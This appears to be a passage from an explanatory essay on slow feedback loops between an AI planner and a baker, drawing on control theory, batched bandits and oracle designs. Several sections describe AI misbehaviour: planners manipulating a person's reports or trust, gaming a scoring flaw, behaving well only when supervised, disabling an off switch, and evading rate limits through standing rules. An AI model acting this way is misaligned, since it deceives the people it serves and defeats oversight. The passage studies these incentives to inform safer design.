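Whether probing matters in the long run depends on how much ordinary actions reveal. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, studied a system in which small actions return almost nothing but noise. In their model, certainty-equivalent control amounts to replanning, because the best fixed plan from any estimate begins with the action this controller would take. When the estimate is near zero,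 the controller acts weakly and so learns little. If its actions return very little information, no policy can beat the best fixed plan by more than a constant total, however long the run. If they return a lot, the controller's advantage over the fixed plan grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a middle range, the controller gains only a constant total, while a policy that occasionally takes a stronger action to get a clear reading gains in proportion to the number of rounds.

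The olive loaf at even odds is like that middle range. Over many Fridays, a planner that probes would eventually sell out about 90% of the time in towns that like olives and 60% of the time in the others, for an average of 75%, while the replanner would stay at 60%.

A planner can stay wrong about something even when it receives data on it. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a decision maker who repeatedly chooses an action, observes the response, updates an estimate of how sensitive the response is to the action, and acts as if the estimate were exact. With positive probability, the estimates converge to a wrong value at which further observations no longer correct them. The baker's planner could likewise settle on a wrong estimate of how much her customers care about price, and twelve weeks of honest reports might not correct it.

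### When reports become worth influencing

A closed-loop planner picks its advice a to maximise

E[g(a) + V(I′)],

where g(a) is this week's result, I′ is everything the planner will know after the next report, and V is the expected value of the later weeks given that knowledge. The olive trial raises V because it makes I′ more informative, but anything else about the advice that changes the report also counts through V.

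In the trial at even odds, once the olive loaf is in the oven, the reports raise expected sell-outs by about 0.23, because without them the planner would go back to the seeded loaf. The planner therefore has a reason to ask the baker to write down whether the batch sold out, which is harmless. It has the same reason to exaggerate how much depends on her reply, or to press her to put a camera over the counter. A replanner has no such reason, because it calculates each list as if no report would come.

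The incentive is more troubling if the planner is scored on what the baker reports rather than what she sells. In an example without the olive loaf, suppose the planner could use its first message to persuade her to count a batch as sold out when only a few loaves remain. The message leaves less room for useful baking advice, so the chance that she reports a sell-out in the first week falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The looser standard then raises that chance to 0.7 in each of the next two weeks. Over the three weeks, the expected number of reported sell-outs rises from 1.8 to 1.9, although she sells no more bread.

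A planner that considers only the first week would not send this message, because sending it loses 0.1 that week. A replanner that adds up all three weeks would send it. This replanner ignores the information in later reports, but it can still plan for a change in how the baker will write them. The protection comes from ignoring later rounds altogether, which replanning doesn't guarantee.

| | Considers this week only | Replans over all remaining weeks | Closed-loop policy |
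|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the olive loaf at even odds | No | No | Yes |
| Gains from making sure the baker reports | No | No | Yes |
| Gains from loosening her standard for later reports | No | Yes | Yes |

The baker's willingness to follow advice works the same way as her standard for reporting. Suppose an easy success this week would make her more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion in week three. A planner that counts results from all the remaining weeks has a reason to arrange that success, even if another suggestion would sell more bread now. A planner that considers only this week has no such reason, because it places no value on her trust in week three.

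Even this planner can have a reason to distort the present report. If its score is the figure the baker types on Sunday, and a flattering message on Monday makes her round up, then the message raises the score within the week.

### How a short horizon can fail

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon as one way to make an AI less able to form complex, dangerous plans. For the baker's planner, this could mean scoring each Monday's advice only on the following Friday. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but a developer can lose the benefit without changing what the planner calculates on any given Monday.

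One way is through training. Suppose a developer has two versions of the planner, neither of which looks beyond the present week, and one happens to have a habit of starting with the message about counting batches. If the developer keeps whichever version has the higher reported total after three weeks, the one with the habit wins by 1.9 to 1.8. Repeated over many versions, this selection favours habits that raise later totals, just as deliberate planning would. Experiments would have to show whether real training produces such habits, but the week-by-week calculation doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a non-agentic AI includes a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world, which would remove the three-week total from training.

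A planner's goal can also make later rounds matter to its choices. The 2009 lecture notes describe controllers that search only one step ahead but choose the action with the lowest sum of its immediate cost and an estimate of all later costs. A planner scored every Friday on how promising the shop looks would be similar. The person giving the score would be guessing at future sales, so the planner would have a reason to make the future look good. The same applies if the model has picked up a goal such as keeping the baker as a customer. Checking whether a planner ignores later rounds therefore requires looking at what its score or goal measures as well as how far ahead it searches.

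Slow results cause a further difficulty when an answer is split between two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who require an oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, considered a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. One oracle might supply the first five bits and another the last five. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could contribute part of a dangerous message and be rewarded for the message's effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each answer checked and rewarded before anyone asks the next question.

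The bakery cannot always meet this condition. If a new flour shows its benefit only after three months, the planner will have given about a dozen more rounds of advice before anyone can score the first. The score for the flour will partly reflect that later advice, so the weeks are no longer separate episodes. Waiting three months between questions would restore the separation. Scoring the flour on its first week would too, but that score would miss the later benefit.

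### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design that removes the reward for influencing people even if the AI is extremely capable. Their counterfactual oracle answers a question, and with some small probability a program hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. The program waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. In symbols, the reward is

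R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. With a score such as −(F − o)², the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F on the assumption that nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulated its readers would earn nothing, because the oracle can earn a reward only when it has no readers. The design does depend on a scoring program that the oracle cannot tamper with.

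Suppose the baker asks the oracle how many rye loaves she will sell on Tuesday, and the program hides one forecast in twenty from her. When a forecast is hidden, she bakes as she would without one, and the till records the actual sales. The oracle learns from those days to predict what she would sell without seeing a forecast. This determines which number it should give when several different forecasts would each come true if she read them.

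It also makes the oracle less accurate on the days when she does read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits rose when people read a high prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. One company would have made 6 with no published prediction, but it made 7.8 after a prediction of 6 was published. The only prediction that would have come true once published was 10.5.

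Advice is harder to score than forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the program records the result. To ask about the olive loaf, the baker would have to bake it in the hidden weeks without having seen the oracle's answer. She also could not ask another oracle the same question the following Monday, because the first might anticipate this, and its forecast would then allow for the effect of the second one's answer.

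This scoring therefore cannot use the results of advice that the baker followed, because she has to read advice to follow it, and I is zero whenever she reads it. If the developer rewarded those results, F would depend on what the oracle had told her, and the oracle would again have an incentive to choose its words for their effects. She could still include past results as background to a new question, but they would not count towards any score.

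Most of the loop's feedback therefore can't be used as reward. With one question a week and one erasure in twenty, the bakery would supply two or three scored answers a year. The chart of the fictional-company experiment has a marker for every 500 erased episodes, which one bakery would take about 190 years to supply. A developer would have to pool many shops, or hide far more answers and leave the bakers without advice for longer.

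Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which chooses from a short list of answers checked in advance, can learn from advice that people follow. For choosing a research project, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. Two similar bakeries could do the same with a list of thirty-two approved changes. One would make the change the planner chose, and the other would make one picked at random. The planner's answer would then affect the result that determines its reward, so safety would depend on the approved list and on settling each score before asking the next question.

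## How few rounds and how few bits are enough

The baker's planner gets one report a week, with little information in it. How much this limits the planner depends on the task. Three or four well-timed rounds are nearly enough to find the better of two options whose value stays the same. Far more are needed to control a process that changes quickly, or one whose deviations grow unless someone corrects them.

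### Two buns and a million customers

Suppose a bakery chain expects a million customers and can offer each one either an almond bun or a plum bun. Nobody knows which sells better, and the chain can find out only by offering both, so it will offer the worse one many times. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown average value and sees only the result of the option chosen.

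The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected shortfall from always choosing the best option. Over T trials it is

R_T = T μ* − E[μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T],

where μ* is the average value of the best option and μ_t that of the option chosen on trial t. If 60% of customers accept an almond bun and 50% a plum one, each offer of plum adds 0.1 to the regret.

In the batched version, results arrive only at the end of a round, so the chain must choose all of a round's offers using only the results of earlier rounds. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, analysed this version for two options. They had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups because they can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options.

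With B rounds, the lowest regret that a method can guarantee, however close or far apart the options turn out to be, is of order

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−B))).

For a million trials, with constants and logarithmic factors dropped, this gives:

| Rounds | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 |

With one round, the chain has to choose all million buns before it sees any results, which is an open-loop plan. Adding a second round removes 99% of the regret on this scale. With four rounds, even switching to a report after every customer would cut the remaining regret by less than half.

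The two-round case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose the chain offers both buns equally to the first n of its T customers, then commits to whichever sold better. If one bun is far better, the trial loses on the order of n sales. If the two are close, the chain may pick the wrong one, because n results can't reliably reveal a difference much smaller than 1/√n. A mistake of that size, repeated over the remaining customers, loses about T/√n sales. The two losses balance when n = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million. The trial could then miss a difference of one sale per hundred customers, which over a million customers also adds up to about 10,000 lost sales.

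A third round lets the chain begin with a much smaller trial, because it can later correct a choice that was slightly wrong. It would look at the results after about 2,700 customers and again after about 139,000. The first trial needs few customers to detect large differences, and the second is long enough to detect small ones. In Gao and colleagues' schedule, each decision point is a fixed number times the square root of the one before.

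A planner needs about log log T rounds, where T is the number of trials, to get within a constant factor of what it could achieve with unlimited rounds. Perchet and colleagues' formula, log₂ log T, gives about 3.8 rounds for a million trials and 4.8 for a trillion. Gao and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed can't grow more slowly than log log T. They also showed that a planner gains almost nothing by using earlier results to choose the length of the next round.

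### What a few rounds require

All of this depends on each round containing many trials. The chain can learn from 2,700 customers in a morning, but the baker can test only one set of opening hours a week, so twelve weeks allow only twelve trials. A slow loop is much better suited to work that people can divide into many parallel tests, which helps explain how some laboratory loops could manage with five or six rounds.

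The rounds also have to differ greatly in size. With four rounds, the chain should check its results after roughly 1,600, 63,000 and 400,000 customers. If the four rounds were equal, it would offer the worse bun to 125,000 people before seeing any results. Perchet and colleagues found that equal rounds do poorly in general, with regret that can reach the order of T/B. A loop with reports every Sunday has equal rounds by default. The baker would do better to report on the first evening, then after a few days, and then perhaps not for a month.

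In simulations, Perchet and colleagues compared rounds of well-chosen sizes with UCB2, a standard method that updates far more often. The better option had an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5. With normally distributed results and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, five rounds produced less regret than UCB2 did with roughly fifty. UCB2 did better in most of the other comparisons. But they calculated that in a health study that measures outcomes six months after treatment, UCB2 could take 28 years, while their schedule would take a year and a half.

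Other standards of success require more rounds. The table describes the worst case over all possible differences between the buns. A planner may instead be expected to do nearly as well as possible for whatever difference actually exists, so that its regret is very small when one bun is clearly better. Under that standard, limiting the planner to B rounds multiplies its regret over T trials by about T^(1/B). For a million trials, the factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three and 10 with six, and it takes thirteen rounds to bring it below 3. Gao and colleagues proved that a planner needs nearly log T rounds to meet this standard, which is still few compared with a million trials.

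Having few rounds also increases regret more when the planner doesn't know how hard its problem is. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, studied choices in which the better option depends on circumstances, such as almond buns selling better on cold days. The difficulty depends on how often the two options are almost equally good. A planner that sees every result at once can learn this as it goes without extra regret, but one with a fixed number of rounds has to set its schedule without fully knowing it. With one circumstance, such as temperature, and the simplest smoothness assumption, their formula gives a penalty factor of about 28 for two rounds and a million trials, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For four rounds, the formula's lower bound on the penalty is only about 2. The penalty disappears once the number of rounds reaches the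 order of log log T.

The reports can be very short. In Perchet and colleagues' method, the planner needs to be told after each early round only whether almond is clearly ahead, plum is clearly ahead, or it is too soon to tell. Before the last round it needs only the name of the leader. With four rounds there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible sets of reports, so just over four bits are enough for all million customers. The executor has to keep the tallies and run the test correctly, so shortening the reports moves work, and a chance to make mistakes, from the planner to the executor.

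These results give little reason to hope that a slow loop will be a weak one. If the facts don't change and tests can run in parallel, a planner that gets reports from people only four times can find the best option almost as efficiently as one that gets them constantly.

### When the best choice changes

A few rounds are no longer enough if rewards can change while the planner waits. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) considered the adversarial version, in which rewards can follow any sequence, including the one that hurts the planner most. They proved that with B rounds, the regret, or shortfall from the best single option in hindsight, is at least of order T/B.

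Their proof uses an example that is barely adversarial. Neither bun sells until, at some random moment, one of them becomes popular and stays so. On average this happens halfway through a round, and the planner can't tell which bun has changed until the round ends. For the rest of that round it offers the wrong bun about half the time, so it loses a quarter of the round's trials on average. With T trials split into B equal rounds, the average loss is T/(4B).

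| Rounds for a million trials | Order of regret if values never change | Average loss from one sudden change, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 62,500 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The middle column leaves out constants, so the two columns are best compared by how much their values shrink as rounds are added. Going from four rounds to a hundred barely helps when nothing changes, but it cuts the loss from a sudden change by a factor of 25. In the adversarial version, matching the best order of regret takes at least about √(T/K) rounds for T trials and K options, by Esfandiari and colleagues' bound. With two options and a million trials, that is about 700 rounds.

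If the planner fixes the length of every round in advance, an opponent can pick a new winning bun at random for each round, which raises the regret further, to at least order T/√B. Esfandiari and colleagues also found that the best possible regret in this case is of order √(T(K + T/B)), ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the regret with unlimited feedback only when each round contains about as many trials as there are options, which for two buns means a report after about every two customers.

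A single change sets the baker back by a fraction of a week. When most of the town stopped reading the local paper, she wasted some of her advertising until the problem showed up over the next few Sundays. A slow loop can absorb a change like that a few times a year. It has more trouble with a rival across the street who reads her offers on Monday and undercuts them on Tuesday, because her planner gets no report of it until Sunday and he can do it again the next week.

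Slowness therefore handicaps a planner most when it faces something that reacts faster than its rounds, such as a competitor, a market or a security team. It matters much less when the planner is looking for a better recipe, and many ambitious projects consist largely of problems that don't change while the planner works on them. Esfandiari and colleagues left open how regret depends on the number of changes between the two extremes, although the T/B bound already holds with a single change.

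### A deviation that doubles every day

When a planner is choosing between buns, the buns stay as they are if it does nothing. But some processes drift further off target the longer nobody corrects them. For these processes, control theorists have worked out exactly how much information the reports must carry.

Imagine that the baker keeps a sourdough starter, the live culture that raises her bread, and that any departure from the right acidity doubles each day if she leaves it alone. In symbols,

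x_{n+1} = a x_n − u_n + w_n,

where x is the deviation, a is the growth factor (here 2), u is the correction the planner orders, and w is a fresh disturbance such as a warm night. The planner never sees x. It knows only what the baker reports.

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information needed to keep such a system within bounds. If a single quantity grows by a factor of *a* between reports and disturbances continue, each report must carry more than log₂ *a* bits. If several quantities grow, each report must carry more than the sum of their log₂ *a* values. Quantities that shrink on their own add nothing to this sum. For example, a shop with deviations that multiply by 2, 1.5 and 0.8 a day would need more than 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits a day.

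Several researchers reached versions of this result. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general proofs. Nair and Evans studied systems with random disturbances in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005).

The threshold follows from counting the possible messages. Suppose the planner knows only that the deviation lies within some range. A report with m possible messages can divide that range into m parts. The deviation then grows by a factor of a before the next report. The planner's uncertainty therefore grows every round if m is smaller than a, whatever the planner orders, and if m is larger it shrinks until new disturbances keep it from shrinking further.

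*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that the smallest number of distinct messages that works is the whole-number part of a, plus one. If the baker's deviation grew by half each day (a = 1.5), two messages would be enough, and she could report only "too sour" or "too mild". If disturbances never exceeded one unit a day, the planner could keep the starter within four units of its target by ordering a three-unit correction every day, towards milder or sourer depending on her report. A deviation of four units would grow to six, the correction would reduce it to three, and a disturbance could bring it back to four at most.

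If the deviation doubles every day, each daily report must carry more than one bit, so two possible messages are no longer enough. Three are enough, and the baker could add "about right" as the third. If she reports once a week, the deviation grows by a factor of 2⁷ = 128 between reports, so each report must carry more than seven bits, which requires at least 129 different messages.

### What a longer weekly report cannot replace

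More than seven bits a week is the same rate as more than one bit a day, so one long weekly report can replace seven short daily ones if the only goal is to keep the starter from running away. Control is worse with weekly reports, though, because disturbances grow while the planner waits. A one-unit error just after Sunday's report will be a 128-unit error by the next one.

Caltech's *Lecture quantization* gives a lower limit on the deviation that remains even when the reports carry enough information. For a single quantity with disturbances of up to w units per round, the largest deviations will eventually reach at least

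w / (1 − a/m).

With daily reports, w is 1, but with weekly reports, seven daily disturbances can build up to 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 units before the planner receives a report.

| Reports on the starter | Bits per week | Limit on the deviation, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, 3 messages | 11.1 | 3 |
| Daily, 4 messages | 14.0 | 2 |
| Weekly, 129 messages | 7.0 | 16,383 |
| Weekly, 1,000 messages | 10.0 | 146 |
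| Weekly, 2,187 messages | 11.1 | 135 |
| Weekly, unlimited detail | Unlimited | 127 |

If the baker reports one of three words each evening, the reports carry as much information per week as one of 2,187 numbers sent each Sunday. But the daily words keep the starter within 3 units, while the weekly number keeps it only within 135. Even laboratory measurements every Sunday could not get that figure below 127. More bandwidth can keep a slow loop from failing, but what happens between reports limits how much it can help.

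These figures rest on several assumptions that simplify a real bakery. The limits above assume that disturbances have a known maximum, and a fixed scale of messages breaks down if a rare event can exceed that maximum. Kostina and colleagues' method handles this by occasionally using a report to check whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the planner stops correcting and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds one that contains the deviation. The same "yes" or "too sour" therefore means different things at different times, and the planner has to remember earlier reports to interpret it, which it could not do if its conversation started blank each day.

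If the planner doesn't know the growth factor exactly, the minimum data rate depends on the width of its uncertainty as well as on the instability, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014). Mistaken reports also matter. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if no method of encoding can rule out errors in the reports, the chance of a very large deviation falls no faster than a power of its size. Under a cube law, for instance, a deviation ten times as large would be only a thousand times rarer. A baker who sometimes types the wrong word would have an occasional disaster even if she usually kept the starter under control.

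The theorem also covers only linear systems, in which a deviation twice as large grows twice as much. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* points out that in nonlinear systems, holding a system near a point, keeping it inside a region and recovering it from anywhere are separate problems, and a single formula no longer covers all three. Sales, reputations and rivalries are hardly linear, so the theorem is more useful for understanding why delay matters than for calculating how many bits a particular business needs.

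The planner can also get around the limit without sending messages more often or using more bandwidth. Instead of ordering a correction on Monday, it can give the baker a rule to smell the starter every evening and feed it extra flour if it is sour. She then runs a daily loop herself, and the planner only needs to improve the rule once a week. The theorem still applies, but to the channel between what she smells and what she does. A slow planner can therefore govern a fast process as long as its executor will follow standing instructions. Anyone who relies on a weekly pace to keep a planner away from fast processes would have to check its plans for such rules, because counting its messages would not reveal them.

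### Thirty-two safe changes, twelve times

The same counting applies to the planner's outgoing messages. Even if it knew the state of the starter perfectly, a planner that could choose only among m fixed corrections could not control a deviation that grows more than m-fold between messages. With thirty-two approved corrections, it could easily control a deviation that doubles daily if it sent one correction a day, but not if it sent one a week, because the deviation would grow 128-fold between messages.

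Limiting the number of bits restricts a planner's ability to disrupt a process much less than its ability to keep one steady. Holding an unstable process steady takes information in every round, but one bad message can disrupt it. A single wrong order on a Monday could put the starter 128 units out by the following Monday. The limit also restricts only how many alternatives the planner can choose between, not how much they differ. If the two permitted answers are "keep the shop" and "sell the shop", one bit decides whether the shop is sold.

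Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle relies on the content of its list of answers as well as the list's length. Designers who want to allow general answers that they can't inspect one by one would estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. That estimate would be hard to make with any confidence. Repeated short answers can also add up to a harmful length, and a slower pace only delays this. A planner that answers yes or no once a day sends 365 bits in a year, enough for about 45 characters of ordinary text. If the shortest harmful message took a hundred bits, a planner sending five bits a week would reach that length in twenty weeks, and one sending five bits a second would reach it in twenty seconds.

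Approving each answer doesn't mean approving their combinations either, as Armstrong and O'Rourke warned. The baker's thirty-two changes might include buying a second oven on credit and giving up the hotel's standing order. She could afford either alone, but together they might leave her unable to pay the lender. There are 1,024 ordered pairs of changes, which she could perhaps check in an afternoon or two. With one change a week for twelve weeks, there are 32¹², or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences.

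She doesn't have to check every combination of changes in advance. She can review the thirty-two changes again every Monday, when the loop returns to her, and judge them by the shop's current state. For example, once she has bought the oven, she can strike out the change that would now lose her the hotel. That comes to 384 checks over twelve weeks, which a faster loop might not leave her time to do. These checks catch a dangerous combination only if the danger is visible one step ahead. A series of changes could each look reasonable after the one before and still take the shop somewhere she would never have agreed to go.

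Whether a planner would look for such a series depends on how its developers reward it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is to settle each reward before asking the next question. The rule works best for questions that split into small parts, each of which people can verify before going on. The baker can verify by Saturday whether the half loaves sold out on Friday, but can't verify that quickly whether a step begins a good five-year plan.

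Fewer bits are no help at all with self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the baker asks which of thirty-two loaves will sell best next month, and puts whichever one the planner names in the window. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. To define this they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

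where R(o′) is the reward for answer o′. If a loaf would have been the best seller anyway, the question passes. If the window display decides the matter, the planner is choosing the result rather than predicting it, and five bits are all it needs to do so. Twelve such questions would let it make twelve choices for the shop while appearing only to forecast.

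## What happens when people veto steps or report selectively

The data-rate results assume that the executor makes every correction the planner orders and sends back honest readings. The baker, however, skips two suggestions in five and chooses each Sunday what to report. Her freedom to refuse is the obvious safeguard in the loop, but some planners learn to work around refusals, and a selective report can mislead a planner even when she means no harm.

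### Which planners learn to avoid a veto

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied learning systems whose chosen action may differ from the one that happens. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. To this they add one function,

P_A(a | π, s),

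the probability that action a happens in state s when the system follows policy π. If nobody interferes, this is just the probability that π chooses a. If the planner always proposes a loyalty card and the baker always refuses, it is zero for the card. Kenton and colleagues, who later redrew the model, make explicit that the system chooses without seeing the override.

A system can avoid overrides by steering towards situations with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch, or by changing its policy to one that a supervisor finds acceptable. Langlois and Everitt show that the learning method determines which of these a system has an incentive to do.

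Q-learning keeps an estimate Q of the long-run value of each action in each state, and moves it towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The formula takes for granted that the best next action will happen, even if a supervisor would block it, so the method learns whatever policy would be best without supervision. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. In "virtual" Sarsa the system's own policy picks that action, and supervision again has no effect on what the system finally learns. In "empirical" Sarsa it is the action that really happened, overrides included, so the system anticipates later overrides and avoids the situations that lead to them. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they adapt to supervision in any way that pays.

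In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned 1 more point in either setting. Before the agent acted for real, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained agents with each method 100 times, and each method produced the same policy every time. The table's last column comes from a separate test.

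| Learning method | Task it chose | In simulation | In the real task | Moved to disable its off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploited | Tried to exploit | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploited | Tried to exploit | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploited | Tried to exploit | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completed honestly | Exploited | Yes |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt prefer the first two methods, even though those methods earned less, because the supervisor kept catching them and the flaw in the scoring stayed visible.

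Ignoring overrides also has a downside. In another test, an agent could drink whisky that made most of its later actions random. The Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents, which had left the off switch alone, drank the whisky because they also ignored this change to their future actions.

What the baker types can determine whether a planner of this kind ignores her vetoes. Q-learning ignores them only if it observes which action was taken. If she reports that she skipped the loyalty card, the method updates its estimates for the three changes she made. If she types only a sales figure, it attributes the figure to all five changes it proposed. It then treats her refusals as part of how the shop responds to a proposal, and learns to plan around them.

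The proofs cover methods that store a table of values and keep trying every action in every state. Nobody trains a language model that way, but the proofs are still relevant to how developers choose between models, because keeping the version with the highest three-week total works like an evolution strategy. A planner chosen that way could end up avoiding refusals even if nobody intended it.

### When the best plan is bad advice

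Planning around refusals can also be plain good sense. Suppose the bakery makes 1,000 dollars a week, and the planner suggests a double batch on Friday followed by a half-price sale of the leftovers on Saturday. With both steps the shop makes 1,100 dollars. With the double batch alone it makes 700, because the unsold bread goes in the bin. If the baker follows each suggestion with probability θ, independently of the other, the expected result is

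(1 − θ) × 1,000 + θ × [θ × 1,100 + (1 − θ) × 700] = 1,000 + θ(400θ − 300).

If she follows her usual 60% of suggestions, this comes to 964 dollars, less than she would make with no advice. The plan beats that only if she follows more than 75% of them. Although she would earn the most by taking both steps, it is therefore better to advise her to take neither.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out the general theory. They call θ the adherence level and model what a person actually does as a mixture of the recommended policy and her own habits:

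π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

A person who follows only some recommendations can do worse than if she ignored them all, because the ones she follows may lead to situations her habits handle badly. In a small worked example, with later rewards discounted by half at each step, the recommended policy would earn 0.55 and the person's habits 0.50, but following the advice half the time earns only 0.275. Changing the example can make the loss arbitrarily large.

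A mixture of the planner's choices and the person's habits can also earn more than either alone. Half-following earns 0.775 if her habits happen to be excellent in the situation the planner leads her to. She would never have tried that opportunity on her own, and she uses it better than the planner would have.

Simulations give more realistic ranges for the losses. In a machine-repair problem where the operator's habit was never to repair anything, advice that assumed full adherence lost up to 13.34% compared with advice adjusted to the operator. In a drug-dosing problem, the loss reached 6.52% when the habit was a low dose but was close to zero when the habit was a high one. Adjusting the advice makes no difference when decisions don't affect later ones, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. The baker's decisions usually do affect later ones, because Friday's batch determines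 what she has to sell on Saturday.

In the model, adjusted advice never does worse than no advice, and the planner doesn't need an exact value of θ because it can plan for the lowest plausible one. The possible gain rises with adherence, so a planner scored on results also benefits from making the baker more compliant.

### Learning how someone will respond

The best recommendation may depend on what a person does when she ignores it, as well as on how often she complies. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026) simulated a driving assistant that recommends an acceleration to a driver following another car. The best action was to speed up gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared. The simulated drivers complied 45% of the time. Those who ignored advice to take this action mostly braked, while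 those who ignored advice to hold their speed mostly accelerated. The best advice was therefore to hold speed, which had an expected loss of 0.92, compared with 1.02 for recommending the best action. At 90% compliance, the best advice was to speed up gently.

The assistant didn't know these response patterns in advance. It learned which advice worked best by using records of past drivers' actions, with random noise added to each record for privacy. In each run it drew 6,000 recorded responses. One bakery responding to five suggestions a week would take about 23 years to produce that many. But a planner that reads text can learn faster, because the baker can type that she hates loyalty cards.

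Once a planner has learned how someone responds to advice, it chooses the suggestion that will lead them to the action it calculates is best. Suppose a baker charges 3.00 dollars for a loaf and always moves halfway from her own price to the suggested one. A planner that calculates 3.50 as the best price will suggest 4.00. The exaggeration corrects for her habit and does no harm while the habit lasts. If she starts to follow advice exactly, or a new baker who does so takes over in week six, the shop will charge 4.00. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) treats the recommendation as an instrument for moving the final decision towards the adviser's own objective. It analyses a more complicated case, in which the person combines the advice with a signal from a competing source and the adviser allows for both.

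Adapting to people can also help them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how Sun and colleagues changed the box-size recommendations that packers in Alibaba's warehouses were more likely than not to overrule. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

If a planner suggests what the baker would have done anyway, her doing it reveals nothing about whether she follows advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this a censorship issue. A planner that takes later rounds into account therefore has a reason to suggest something she wouldn't normally do, just to see whether she does it. This is Tse's probing applied to the baker instead of the loaf.

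Refusals are also a poor guide to what the planner should do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander that a supervisor stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground. It could avoid being stopped by landing well or by never approaching the ground. When a method rewarded it only for avoiding stops, it learned to stay in the air. Avoiding all stops guarantees the best policy only if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action. If she stops just one bad action, many useless policies also avoid being stopped. A planner trained only to avoid the baker's refusals could end up proposing useless changes, such as moving the rye bread a few inches every week.

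Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to penalise departures from a starting policy that already has some skill at the task. Copying the human's corrections exactly would be risky. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined about 40,000 steps at which people took over from a learning system and found that the people's actions were worse than an expert policy's. The fully trained system also preferred other, higher-valued actions in the same situations.

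### The best of ten results

The baker filters the report as well, and she can mislead the planner without writing anything false. Suppose it proposes ten window displays, each of which would really bring in 1.0 extra customers an hour. She tests them all, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best-looking display will show about

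1.0 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 1.46.

If she reports only the winner, the planner receives a result 46% above the true effect, even though all ten displays are equally good. It may then design ten more displays modeled on the winner. A laboratory screen that feeds back only its top results creates the same problem.

| Displays tested | Expected result of the winner | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
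| 2 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

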